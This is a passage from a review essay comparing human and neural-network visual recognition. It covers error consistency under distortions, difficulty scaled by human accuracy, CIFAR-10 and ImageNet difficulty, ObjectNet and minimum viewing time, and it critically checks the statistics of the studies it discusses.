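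The results are consistent with that idea but do not confirm it. Networks with the same training could also share sound rules and fail on the same pictures because those pictures contain little useful information. Differences in accuracy probably also lower some of the figures. A network trained on stylised photographs should be much better at recognising them than an ordinary network, which limits how similar their errors can be.

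### Distortions that are rare on the web

Geirhos and colleagues noted in 2021 that CLIP's training data probably included many greyscale and low-contrast pictures. Good scores on such pictures may therefore only repeat the success of the specialists from 2018. *LAION-C* uses artificial distortions to avoid this problem. Its name refers to LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, and to ImageNet-C, an older test that applies blur, noise, weather effects and compression to ImageNet photographs.

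Li and colleagues searched LAION for the older distortions and easily found examples of them. They then designed six new ones:

| Distortion | How it changes the photograph |
|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with an unrelated picture of similar average colour |
| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways and moves the colour channels apart |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short strokes of the local average colour |
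| Geometric shapes | Covers it with 150 to 1,000 circles, squares, stars and other figures |
| Stickers | Covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs |
| Luminance checkerboard | Lightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14 by 14 grid |

Two further checks support the claim that the LAION-C distortions are less familiar to models than those in ImageNet-C. Models that scored about equally well on ImageNet-C differed widely on LAION-C. By a standard measure based on a network's features, the distance between LAION and LAION-C was about 70, compared with about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. A distortion can also be hard because it destroys the object, so low accuracy alone is poor evidence that it is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues therefore trained a large vision transformer on photographs with the new distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51% to 94% on vertical lines and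 from 45% to 81% on mosaics, so a good deal of information had survived.

The human participants had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture, compared with 200 milliseconds in the earlier experiments. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five strengths of each distortion. EVA-G and EVA02-L are large vision transformers, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are vision-language models from 2024.

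| | Overall | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical lines | Shapes | Stickers | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 67.5 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 97.2 |
| EVA02-L | 66.8 | 53.6 | 78.2 | 58.2 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 93.6 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 42.8 | 65.1 | 45.4 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 34.9 | 46.2 | 37.0 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 84.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 23.4 |
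| Best person | 55.2 | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 63.4 |
| Average person | 47.0 | 50.8 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 53.1 |

The models' overall lead comes from shapes, stickers and the checkerboard. On the other three distortions, the best person and the best model were within five points of each other. Each participant seems to have worked on only two of the six distortions, so the best human score for each distortion is the highest among about six people, and the overall figure combines scores from different people.

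The models' large leads on shapes and stickers may not reflect better recognition of the object. At the strongest setting, both distortions hide more than 90% of it. Li and colleagues suspect that the models use the background that remains visible as a possible shortcut. For example, water visible between the stickers could be enough for a model to answer "boat". This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for instance by changing the background.

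For the checkerboard, they suggest that a vision transformer benefits from handling patches separately because it can process light and dark cells independently. That can't be the whole explanation, because a large CNN in the same comparison scored 77.4%, also well above the best person's score.

Li and colleagues conclude that today's models reach high accuracy by strategies unlike those of people. Their evidence is the error consistency between models and people, which their paper gives as 0.15 to 0.45 in one place and 0 to 0.4 in another. Both ranges are hard to interpret because each picture received only one human answer, so they can't be compared with how consistent people are with one another. Large differences in accuracy would also lower the figures. The accuracies are convincing evidence that some models now cope with strange distortions better than people do, but the error consistencies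 are much weaker evidence that they do it differently.

### Fine detail in scenes and mammograms

Blur removes fine detail and keeps coarse structure, while a high-pass filter does the reverse. De Cesarei, Cavicchi and colleagues (2021), in *Do Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Use Visual Information Similarly*, applied both to 576 pictures that 14 people and four CNNs sorted into animals and vehicles. A third manipulation scrambled the positions of an image's components. People and networks both improved as the damage decreased, but they differed most in accuracy and in which pictures they got right when only fine detail remained.

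Fine detail without its coarse surroundings is faint and looks unlike any ordinary photograph, which may be why even networks that supposedly depend on texture had difficulty with it. The networks did better after whitening, a procedure that evens out the strength of coarse and fine detail, roughly as early stages of vision do, so their difficulty came at least partly from how the detail was presented. De Cesarei and colleagues suggest that CNNs may use only part of the information that people use, such as coarse structure.

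Neural networks appear to use more of the fine detail in mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, than radiologists do. Makino and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, blurred mammograms and compared how the judgments of both groups changed. If an observer's judgments stay the same after blur removes a detail, the observer did not need that detail.

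The researchers analysed two kinds of lesion separately. Microcalcifications are tiny calcium deposits that appear as bright specks, so even moderate blur can erase them. Soft tissue lesions, such as masses, are usually larger and remain visible under stronger blur. Combining the two could hide a difference between radiologists and a network. Suppose that blur lowers radiologists' accuracy by 30 points on microcalcifications and not at all on soft tissue lesions, while it lowers the network's accuracy by 20 points on microcalcifications and 10 on soft tissue lesions. With equal numbers of the two lesion types, the radiologists and the network would each lose 15 points on average, and they would seem to use the same detail.

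For microcalcifications, the results did not settle whether radiologists and networks used different features. For soft tissue lesions, the networks relied on fine detail that radiologists ignored, and this detail lay outside the areas that radiologists found most suspicious. This difference between radiologists and networks appeared only when the researchers analyzed the two kinds of lesion separately.

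The detail could be a shortcut. Scanners and image processing leave fine traces in images, and a hospital might use one machine for routine screening and another for women who already have symptoms. A network could then associate the second machine's traces with cancer, so it would score well at that hospital but fail at one with different equipment.

The detail could also be a real sign of disease. Cancer may slightly alter the tissue around a mass in ways that radiologists have never learned to look for, or that are too faint for them to see. In that case, a network that ignored the detail would resemble a radiologist more closely but make worse diagnoses.

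Blurring can't distinguish these explanations, because it removes both scanner traces and subtle signs of disease. A better test would compare women with and without cancer who were examined on the same machine. If the fine detail still helped to tell them apart, the scanner could not be the reason. Testing the network at hospitals with other equipment would then show whether the detail is also useful there.

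## Comparing errors at equal difficulty for people

Blur and contrast settings have no common scale, so the settings alone are not enough to tell which amount of blur makes an image as hard to recognize as a contrast of 5% does. An experiment that averages over all the settings of each distortion therefore mixes differences in how much observers could still see with differences in the cues they relied on.

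In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu and colleagues try to keep difficulty constant so that differences in evidence are easier to see. They reuse the human answers that Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues collected for 14 of the 17 sets of images in model-vs-human. In that collection, people are at chance on three of the eight strengths of one eidolon distortion, but on only the lowest of the seven reduced contrast levels. People at chance agree on very little, so averaging over all strengths can mislead. It would lower agreement more for the eidolon distortion than for contrast, whatever cues the two distortions affect.

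Xu and colleagues scale every distortion by its effect on human accuracy. Some earlier researchers chose distortion strengths that looked about equally bad to them, which is subjective. Others scaled each distortion by how much it hurt AlexNet's performance, which makes the scale depend on the peculiarities of one old network.

### A difficulty score from human accuracy

The calculation starts by converting each person's accuracy a into a logit, the logarithm of the odds of being right:

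logit(a) = ln( a / (1 − a) )

Accuracies on undistorted pictures bunch up near the top of the scale, and the logit spreads them out. A fall in accuracy from 95% to 90% lowers the logit by 0.75, while a fall from 75% to 70% lowers it by only 0.25. The larger change makes sense because the first fall doubles the number of errors.

The score for a distortion at a given strength is then

score = (mean logit, distorted − mean logit, undistorted) / standard deviation of the undistorted logits

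Suppose everyone names 75% of the blurred pictures correctly, accuracy on undistorted pictures is typically 95%, and the undistorted logits have a standard deviation of 0.6. The logit of 95% is 2.94 and that of 75% is 1.10. The difference is −1.85, and dividing by 0.6 gives a score of about −3.1. Any contrast setting with the same score would count as equally difficult, even if the pictures looked very different.

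Statisticians call this score Glass's Δ. It divides by the spread in the undistorted condition only, which puts every distortion in the same units. Some distortions affect people very unevenly, and dividing by the large spread they produce would make them seem milder than they are.

The real baseline consists of 28 accuracies, from four people on each of seven undistorted image sets. Their mean logit is 2.14, or an accuracy of about 89%, and their standard deviation is 0.28. An accuracy of 75% is therefore about 3.7 standard deviations below the mean, and guessing among sixteen categories is about 17 below. One setting of the blur filter was about as hard for people as one setting of the high-pass filter, which keeps only fine detail, although the resulting pictures look very different.

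Xu and colleagues also tested whether accuracy in each condition differed significantly from the baseline, but with only four participants, this test can't measure how difficult each condition is. The p-value reaches its minimum once all four participants score below every baseline value. Contrasts of 10% and 1% therefore have the same p-value, 0.00154, although people score far above chance at 10% and at chance at 1%. For one eidolon distortion, the mildest setting differed significantly from the baseline but the next stronger setting did not, which suggests that chance differences between small groups of participants affect some of these results.

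### Four groups of conditions

Xu and colleagues grouped conditions of similar difficulty by fitting a mixture of bell curves to the scores. Four curves scored best on two standard criteria, which reward a close fit and penalise extra curves. The table lists the four groups and how much people agreed with one another in each.

| Group | People's accuracy | Error consistency between people | Misclassification agreement between people |
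|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Close to the undistorted level | Based on few errors | Based on very few shared errors |
| Near | Moderately lower | High and similar across distortions | Fairly high, but variable |
| Far | Much lower, but above chance | Lower for most distortions, and uneven | Considerably lower |
| Extreme | At chance | Much lower | Lowest |

The extreme group consists of the conditions in which people perform at chance. Xu and colleagues leave it out when they compare models with people because people's errors there have almost no common pattern for a model to match. Dividing by a human ceiling close to zero would also make the result meaningless.

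Xu and colleagues describe the groups as qualitatively different regimes of perceptual difficulty. The evidence for that is thin, because the groups also depend on which distortion strengths earlier experimenters chose. The eidolon distortions doubled in strength at each step, so a gap between two groups may only reflect the spacing of the tested strengths. The extreme group is compact partly because accuracy can't fall much below chance. The far group is the most diffuse of the four, which Xu and colleagues attribute to sparse sampling. Testing a few more strengths could move that group's borders and change which conditions count toward the model rankings.

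### What people agree about

Within the near group, people's error consistency rose slightly even as their accuracy fell, both when the high-pass filter removed more of the picture and when contrast was reduced. People were evidently failing on the same pictures. Xu and colleagues suggest that these pictures had been slightly harder to begin with and became ambiguous when slightly degraded.

People can agree about which pictures are hard without agreeing about what they show. One eidolon distortion in the near group produced fairly low error consistency but exceptionally high misclassification agreement, so people often failed on different pictures but tended to choose the same wrong label when they failed together. Reducing contrast to 5% had the opposite effect. People agreed unusually well about which pictures they could recognise, but hardly at all about the wrong labels for the rest.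 A plausible explanation is that the same pictures were too faint for anyone to see, so nothing suggested one wrong label over another.

Neither measure can compare errors on different sets of pictures. For that, Xu and colleagues use class-level error divergence, which comes from their earlier paper introducing misclassification agreement. For each true category, it compares how the errors in two sets of answers are distributed over the wrong labels. If people mistake both blurred bears and noisy bears mostly for dogs, the divergence for bears is low, even if the two sets share no pictures of bears.

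People's errors were more alike within a difficulty group than within a distortion type. Comparing conditions in the same group with conditions in different groups gave an effect size of −0.60 for difficulty and −0.16 for distortion type, where a negative number means errors were more alike within the group. Mild blur thus produced errors more like those under mild noise than those under heavy blur.

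Part of this result could come from the calculation. To avoid zeros, the measure adds half an imaginary error for each of the sixteen labels, or eight per category. When people make only two or three real errors on bears, the imaginary errors outnumber them, and every easy condition ends up with nearly the same flat distribution. This would fit the tight cluster of near conditions. Xu and colleagues warn that sparse errors can make two easy conditions look alike by chance.

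### Models as a share of the human ceiling

The comparison covers 31 models. Most are older CNNs such as VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, and the rest are vision transformers and VLMs of the CLIP and BLIP families. For each condition, Xu and colleagues average a model's error consistency and misclassification agreement with people, then divide that by the same average between people. A model that averages 0.20 where people average 0.40 gets a ratio of 0.5. The ranking for each group uses one representative strength of each distortion.

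In the near group, CNNs and VLMs were closer to people than vision transformers were. In the far group, vision transformers and VLMs were about equally close to people, and both were closer than CNNs. All these differences between families were significant at p < 0.01. One sentence in the paper's introduction reverses the order of CNNs and vision transformers, but the abstract, results and discussion all give the order reported here.

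No model came close to the human ceiling on the combined measure. The gap was smaller for wrong labels alone, and in the near group several models approached the level of agreement between people. All three model families often made the same mistakes as people after power equalisation, which gives every picture the same balance of coarse and fine detail.

Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the CNNs' good result under mild damage. Shape and texture may both survive well enough for a CNN and a person to reach the same answer from different evidence, or people may also use texture to some extent when a picture is slightly degraded. Severe damage removes much of the fine detail, which would leave a network with a texture bias little to use.

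Dividing by the human ceiling corrects for disagreement among people, but the resulting ratio also magnifies small differences between models where people agree less, as in the far group. Suppose two models score 0.05 and 0.08 against people. With a ceiling of 0.45, their ratios are 0.11 and 0.18. With a ceiling of 0.15, the ratios are 0.33 and 0.53, which looks like a substantial difference.

### Accuracy as an explanation for the reversal

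Conditions that are equally difficult for people need not be equally difficult for models. Because a gap in accuracy limits error consistency, differences in accuracy alone could reverse the order of CNNs and vision transformers. In this invented example, the last two columns give the highest error consistency that each network could possibly reach with the person:

| | Person's accuracy | CNN's accuracy | ViT's accuracy | Highest possible κ, CNN | Highest possible κ, ViT |
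|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild damage | 75% | 70% | 95% | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Severe damage | 40% | 10% | 35% | 0.29 | 0.89 |

Under mild damage, the vision transformer is too accurate to make many of the person's errors. Under severe damage, its accuracy falls to roughly the person's level, while the CNN's falls nearly to chance. These changes in accuracy are enough to reverse the limits on how many of the person's errors each network can share, without any assumption about which cues the networks use.

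Several of the paper's results fit this account. In the near group, vision transformers often had high accuracy but the poorest match with people. Their error consistency with people exceeded that of CNNs only under blur. People outperformed most models on blurred images, so higher accuracy would have brought a model closer to people. In the far group, CNNs generally had the lowest error consistency, approaching zero under blur and uniform noise, but they remained competitive at low contrast. Most models were more accurate than people there, so an accurate vision transformer had less of an advantage.

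Differences in accuracy are not the whole explanation, because in the far group CNNs also had very low misclassification agreement with people. That measure uses only pictures that both observers get wrong, so differences in accuracy don't limit it in the same way. But it is zero for any observer who always gives the same wrong label. If these CNNs collapsed onto one or two categories, as others did under heavy noise, the low agreement would show that they had stopped giving informative answers. That would be unlike human behaviour, but it wouldn't mean that the CNNs were recognising objects by some other orderly rule.

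The gap between models and people has a similar problem. Klein and colleagues point out in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that two people looking at the same pictures usually have similar accuracies, so we should expect higher error consistency between them than between a model and a person. Dividing a model's error consistency by the human ceiling does not remove this advantage.

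Klein and colleagues propose a partial solution, based on their interpretation of error consistency as a share of copied answers. If people are right on exactly half of the pictures, error consistency equals the share of answers that the model would have had to copy, whatever the model's own accuracy. A scale based on human accuracy makes such conditions easy to find. However, the error consistency of a very accurate model would still be limited. A model that gets 95% of the pictures right could have copied at most 10% of its answers, because half of the copied ones would be wrong.

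### Shared false leads or more guessing

Xu and colleagues conclude that people use different strategies at different levels of difficulty. They suggest that mild damage to an image often hides the right answer and makes a particular wrong one seem likely, so many people would make the same mistake. For example, blur might make a bear look like a dog. Under severe damage, errors would depend more on the individual observer.

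Misclassification agreement falls from the near group to the far group, as this account predicts. It would also fall if people used the same strategy throughout but had to guess more often for the far group. Participants had to choose one of sixteen categories even when they saw nothing recognisable, and two people who guess at random will rarely choose the same label. Guessing would also lower error consistency, since a lucky guess makes one person right on a picture that the other gets wrong.

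Showing the same people the same pictures again would help separate these explanations. Someone with a personal way of interpreting damaged pictures should tend to repeat the same errors, whereas someone who is guessing should often change their answers. Comparing answers from different people who each saw the pictures once can't distinguish these two cases.

With four participants per condition, the human ceiling is calculated from six pairs of people, and each person is in three of them. One inattentive participant would therefore affect half of the comparisons, lowering the ceiling and making every model look better relative to it.

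The choice of representative strengths also matters. Xu and colleagues report that people's error consistency drops sharply under uniform noise in the far group when all strengths are included, yet changes only slightly from near to far at the representative strengths. Both statements may be accurate, but the rankings use only the representative strengths.

### Architecture and training data

Xu and colleagues tested whether models of the same family resemble people in similar ways. They listed each model's agreement with people on every distortion and measured the distance between these lists. Models in the same broad family were closer to one another than to models in other families, and the effect was much stronger in the far group. Closely related models also clustered together within the CNNs and the VLMs, but not reliably within the vision transformers.

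It is less clear whether architecture causes these similarities. All but one of the CNNs and most of the vision transformers were trained on the same ImageNet photographs, so training data does not obviously explain the difference between the two families. The exception among the CNNs, EfficientNet, had a larger training set. The paper's list of models correctly includes it among the CNNs, but the family comparison counts it as a vision transformer.

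Xu and colleagues suggest that knowledge gained from language makes the VLMs' mistakes more human-like, especially when the images are only mildly damaged. The VLMs' much larger and more varied set of training pictures could have the same effect, and the comparison includes no model trained on those pictures without the captions.

The CLIP models provide better evidence that architecture matters. OpenAI trained some with a CNN as the image encoder and others with a vision transformer. Those with a CNN matched people better in the near group than in the far group, as ordinary CNNs did, even though they were trained on captioned images. BLIP matched people unusually closely in both groups, which Xu and colleagues attribute to its training with computer-generated captions, but it is a single model. CLIP dates from 2021 and BLIP from 2022, and no frontier model from 2025 or 2026 was tested, so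 the good result for VLMs may not apply to current ones.

### How stable the rankings are

Until recently, researchers usually reported error consistency without a confidence interval. Geirhos and colleagues noted in *Beyond accuracy* that the interval is not straightforward to calculate, because the agreement expected by chance is estimated from the same answers. Klein and colleagues avoid the problem with bootstrapping. They draw images at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until they have a new set of the same size, then recalculate error consistency. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the result depends on the particular images.

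When they applied this to the 52 models in model-vs-human, every model's 95% interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. The main finding, that people agree with one another more than any model agrees with them, held up. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the original order and the resampled ones was 0.88. By the definition of tau, this means that about 94% of pairs keep their order, not 88% as Klein and colleagues interpret it. With 52 models, the remaining 6% is about 80 pairs that change places.

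Klein and colleagues found a similar pattern in Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by how closely they resemble the brain and human behaviour. CLIP came first, but any of the top ten models could have been second. The intervals for Brain-Score are rougher because Klein and colleagues had to simulate the models' individual answers, which were not available.

These findings matter for the rankings at equal difficulty, which use the same human data. A ranking for one group relies on fewer answers than an average over the whole collection. Each condition contains 160 to 640 images, fewer than the 1,000 trials that Klein and colleagues recommend. They also found wide intervals within a single distortion, and the 17 sets did not all imply similar rankings. The estimate also tends to be too low when there are few trials and an observer's accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. This could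 further reduce the scores of CNNs that fail on almost every image in the far group.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow for conclusions about people in general. Klein and colleagues resampled the images but kept the same participants, typically four to six per experiment. A different group of participants might agree with each other more or less than the original group did, and resampling images doesn't account for that variation.

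Comparisons between model families are more stable than rankings of individual models, because the errors in individual scores partly average out. But Xu and colleagues' significance tests for family differences treat each model as independent evidence, even though all the models were compared with the same few people on the same pictures. An unusual picture or participant could therefore shift the scores of a whole family. The CNNs also include four versions each of VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, and Xu and colleagues found that such closely related models resemble people in similar ways. Adding a fifth VGG would probably lower the p-value but provide little new evidence about CNNs.

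## Images that are hard for people and images that are hard for machines

Even undistorted photographs differ in difficulty, and researchers can sort them by how well either people or networks classify them. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023) sorted them both ways in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*. When they sorted photographs by difficulty for networks, people's accuracy barely changed between the easy and hard ends. When they sorted by difficulty for people, both people and networks did worse at the hard end.

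The photographs came from CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. CIFAR-N adds three labels from crowd workers to each of the 50,000 training pictures. Liu and colleagues treated these as the answers of three human classifiers, which were 82.8%, 81.9% and 82.4% correct. They then trained thirteen networks on crowd labels for 40,000 of the pictures and tested them on the other 10,000. The networks scored between 84.5% and 90.0%. A network can be more accurate than the labels it learned from because the wrong labels for similar pictures tend to differ, while the right ones are the same.

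### What the slopes measure

Liu and colleagues fitted straight lines to accuracy at each level of difficulty. When they measured difficulty by a network's own confidence, the slope for people was 0.11, so human accuracy rose by about one point for every ten-point rise in confidence. When they used the share of networks that got a picture right, the slope for people was 0.08. The slope for networks was 1.00 in both cases.

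A slope of 1.00 reveals little about the pictures. A network's confidence is its estimate of its chance of being right, so if the estimates are accurate, the network is right on 60% of the pictures to which it gives a confidence of 0.6. Sorting pictures by the share of networks that get them right is even more circular, because the networks' average accuracy on pictures that 60% of them get right is 60% by definition. Liu and colleagues tried to avoid this by testing each network on difficulty levels set by the other twelve. But both fitted lines in their appendix have a slope of 1.0000 and an intercept of zero to fifteen decimal places. Real data are very unlikely to fit a line so exactly, so the calculation probably compared the networks' accuracy with itself.

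The human slopes are informative, but they may be too low. The line for agreement predicts a human accuracy of only 76% even where all the networks agree on the right answer. People's overall accuracy was 82%, so they must have done much better than the line predicts on many pictures. This could happen if the fit gave every difficulty level equal weight, even though most pictures were easy for the networks.

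In the paper's results on combining people with networks, a network with standard training was right on 85.0% of the pictures, and at least one of the two, network or person, was right on 95.8%. The person was therefore right on about 72% of the pictures the network got wrong, compared with 84% of those it got right, so people's accuracy falls where this network fails, but not by much.

### Why the two ways of sorting disagree

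The asymmetry can arise simply because more pictures are hard for networks than for people. In this invented example, 1,000 pictures fall into three groups:

| | Pictures | People's accuracy | Networks' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear to both | 800 | 95% | 98% |
| Confusing to networks only | 150 | 95% | 40% |
| Confusing to both | 50 | 50% | 40% |

If we sort the pictures by network difficulty, the hard ones are the 200 in the last two rows. Networks are right on 40% of these and 98% of the rest, while people are right on 84% and 95%. If we sort by human difficulty, only the last 50 pictures are hard. People are right on 50% of these and 95% of the rest, and networks on 40% and 89%. The pictures that confuse people here also confuse networks, but they are too small a part of the networks' hard pictures to lower people's average on them much.

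Careless answers would flatten the human line further. In *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (Ho-Phuoc, 2018), sixty students classified the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures without a time limit and were right 93.9% of the time. The crowd workers were wrong about three times as often on pictures from the same collection. Their errors also overlapped little. A majority vote of the three crowd labels was right on 91.0% of pictures, close to the roughly 92% expected from three equally accurate observers with unrelated errors. Many of the crowd's errors were therefore probably due to haste or inattention, which no measure of a picture's difficulty could predict.

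In the paper's comparison of wrong labels, networks repeated one another's mistakes much more often than people repeated one another's. People shared mistakes with networks about as often as with other people (p = 0.97 for the difference). The networks remained more similar to each other when Liu and colleagues trained them on different sets of crowd labels or built them on different CNN designs.

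The two ways of sorting also used different pictures. Liu and colleagues measured human difficulty with another dataset, CIFAR-H, because CIFAR-N has too few labels per picture to measure human disagreement and doesn't record how long workers took. CIFAR-H has about 50 answers for each of the 10,000 test pictures, while CIFAR-N covers only the training pictures. Averaging over 50 people removes most careless slips, which could make a relationship between human difficulty and network accuracy easier to see. A clean comparison would require the same people to classify the same pictures under both ways of sorting.

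Human accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely changes with a model's confidence, but it rises with confidence in other tasks. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) describes a test in which people matched objects by their three-dimensional shape. The researchers divided the trials into 30 groups by the confidence of VGGT, a model that learns from several views of a scene. Human accuracy was 63.0% in the least confident group and 92.5% in the most confident.

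### The pictures that people get wrong

Ho-Phuoc sorted pictures directly by human errors. Six students classified each picture, which gives seven levels of difficulty:

| Students who were wrong | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pictures | 7,929 | 1,247 | 398 | 212 | 121 | 64 | 29 |
| Students' accuracy | 100% | 83% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 17% | 0% |

The best of five CNNs was right on 97.0% of all the pictures, three percentage points more than the students. Almost all the networks beat the students at the hard levels. Even LeNet, a simple design first used for handwritten characters, beat them at every level where at least three students had failed. But no network matched the students on the 7,929 pictures that all six students got right. The best network scored 98.64% on those.

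Part of this crossover is guaranteed, as it was for crops selected by human failures. People score 0% on the last 29 pictures because Ho-Phuoc put a picture there only if all six students had failed on it, so any network that gets one of them right beats people. Six new students would probably do better on those pictures and slightly worse on the easy ones. Still, the levels reflect real differences in difficulty. If all the pictures had been equally hard, all six students would have been right on about 6,860 of them, and they would almost certainly not have all been wrong on any.

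The totals also show that about 108 of the network's 304 errors were on pictures that all six students got right. The other 196 or so were among the 2,071 pictures that at least one student got wrong. Its error rate was therefore 1.4% on the first group and 9.5% on the second, so pictures that are hard for people are harder for this network too, as Liu and colleagues found. Yet over a third of its errors were on pictures that every student got right.

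Many of the hardest pictures for people seem to show similar animals, such as cats and dogs or deer and horses. Ho-Phuoc suggests that people try to understand the whole scene, while a network may rely on details that match its training pictures, but the experiment didn't test this. The networks had also trained on all 50,000 labelled pictures at this tiny size. The students could practise on as many as they liked, but usually stopped early because most were easy. More practice on the confusing animals might have helped the students.

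### Photographs that nearly every network gets right or wrong

Meding and colleagues tested eleven very different models, including a vision transformer, CLIP and a patch network, on ImageNet photographs. They call the photographs that at least ten models got right "trivial" (46.0%) and those that at least ten got wrong "impossible" (11.5%).

Such uniform results are far from what chance would produce. A related comparison used thirteen networks that were 69% accurate on average, most of them versions of one CNN with different training settings. If their errors had been independent, all thirteen would have been right on fewer than 1% of the photographs and all wrong on almost none. Instead, all thirteen were right on 48.2% and all wrong on 14.3%.

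The error consistency between such networks was about 0.7. When Meding and colleagues kept only the photographs between the two extremes, error consistency fell sharply, in many cases to nearly zero. They conclude that the extremes had hidden real differences between networks. That is partly right, but removing photographs on which all the networks agree also automatically lowers agreement. If there were only two networks, the only photographs left would be those on which they disagreed. With thirteen, the effect is weaker.

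*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested four models trained to resist tiny, deliberate changes, using images generated to make two models give opposite answers. The models agreed with people on between 48.6% and 51.3% of the images made to target them, where chance is 50%, although people's answers were predictable from other people's at least 85% of the time. But when two models give opposite answers, exactly one of them agrees with a given person, so the four scores have to average about 50%. The result shows that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others, but it can't show how often they would agree with people on ordinary photographs.

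### Predicting a network's failure

Meding and colleagues also tested whether people can tell which photographs networks misclassify. Nine people each saw 149 pairs of photographs and chose the photograph in each pair that they thought was harder for a network. All the networks had classified one photograph in the pair correctly and the other incorrectly. Participants chose correctly 81.4% of the time on average, with individual scores from 72% to 89%. Two of the nine knew nothing about research on CNNs.

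People can predict which pictures are hard for networks without finding those pictures hard themselves, so this result need not conflict with the nearly flat line that Liu and colleagues found for people. Someone who sees a dog on a cluttered sofa can name the dog without effort and still suspect that a network will answer "sofa". The pictures in each pair also came from the two extremes of difficulty, which made them easier to tell apart than neighbouring pictures would be, whereas Liu and colleagues included every level.

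A follow-up experiment suggests what people may have noticed. Eight people answered questions about 300 photographs, 100 of each kind. After excluding photographs with suspected label errors, Meding and colleagues found that networks were right on average 64% of the time when a photograph had a clear main category and 37% of the time when it had none. Accuracy was 61% for objects shown in a normal way and 34% for objects shown in a very odd way. It also tended to be lower when a photograph contained more kinds of object (correlation −0.37).

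When a photograph shows several objects, a correct answer can count as an error. If it shows a desk and a computer but its official label is "desk", a network that answers "computer" is marked wrong. A person could fail in the same way, and could predict the network's failure without knowing anything about how networks process images. Some of the "impossible" photographs may therefore be hard only because the scoring accepts a single label.

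Other labels are plainly wrong. Meding and colleagues cite an estimate that about 6% of the ImageNet test photographs are mislabeled, and say that such errors account for only a small part of the impossible group. Their follow-up experiment suggests the share may be larger. They removed suspected label errors and then cut all three groups to the same size, which left 57 photographs in each, so one group had apparently lost 43 of its 100. They don't say which, but it was presumably the impossible group, since a good network's answer will nearly always differ from a wrong label. The effects of clutter and odd presentation remained after the removal, so wrong labels don't explain all of the difficulty.

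### ObjectNet and the effect of clutter

ImageNet photographs often show one object from a familiar angle. Barbu and colleagues created ObjectNet as a harder test by having crowd workers photograph objects in everyday surroundings, varying the background, rotation and viewpoint. The collection has 50,000 photographs in 313 categories, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet, and its licence forbids fine-tuning models on it. The networks Barbu and colleagues tested scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

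Part of that drop came from other objects in the picture. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, drew a box around the labelled object in each photograph from the shared categories and gave six CNNs only the contents of the box. Their accuracy was about 20 to 30 points higher than on the whole photographs. For bananas, one of the easiest categories, it rose from 27% to 70%. Borji estimates that even with boxes, a gap of at least 15 points would remain between ObjectNet and ImageNet. He also found wrong labels, and objects that would be extremely hard for people to recognise.

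### How long people need to look

Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, used both collections to measure difficulty by minimum viewing time, the shortest exposure at which most people can name the object. They chose 50 household categories and cropped every photograph around its object, which removed most of the clutter.

Each participant looked at a cross for half a second and then saw a photograph for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds. A scrambled version of the photograph followed, to interrupt further processing. The participant then chose from a list of all 50 categories, with no time limit. At the five shorter durations, participants had time to look at only one point in the picture.

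The researchers analysed 200,382 answers that 2,647 online workers gave to 4,771 photographs. Seven people saw each photograph at each duration, and nobody saw the same photograph twice. A photograph's minimum viewing time was the shortest duration, such as 100 milliseconds, at which most of the seven answered correctly. For a finer measure, the researchers counted how many of the 42 answers to each photograph were wrong.

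Hard photographs were rare in both collections. Just under 90% of a model's score came from photographs that people find easy. The two collections had very similar distributions of difficulty, even though Barbu and colleagues had designed ObjectNet to be more varied. An early test of 340 photographs from a third collection, COCO, gave much the same result. An average score on any of these collections is therefore a poor measure of how a model handles hard photographs.

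The table gives the percentage accuracy of five models on photographs with three different minimum viewing times. SWSL is a CNN trained partly on unlabelled images.

| | ImageNet, 17 ms | ImageNet, 250 ms | ImageNet, 10 s | ObjectNet, 17 ms | ObjectNet, 250 ms | ObjectNet, 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 91.9 | 62.4 | 55.4 | 76.1 | 34.5 | 18.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 94.4 | 79.6 | 64.7 | 80.3 | 44.8 | 27.0 |
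| SWSL | 96.9 | 87.1 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 62.1 | 57.4 |
| Large ViT | 98.8 | 84.9 | 80.7 | 96.6 | 58.6 | 44.9 |
| Large CLIP model | 98.1 | 86.0 | 72.3 | 97.4 | 78.2 | 70.1 |

Every model did much worse on photographs that people needed longer to recognise. ResNet-50's gap in accuracy between ImageNet and ObjectNet grew from 14 points on the photographs people recognised fastest to 38 on those they recognised slowest. CLIP's gap was about two points or less on both groups. However, CLIP was less accurate than SWSL and the large vision transformer on the ImageNet photographs that took people longest.

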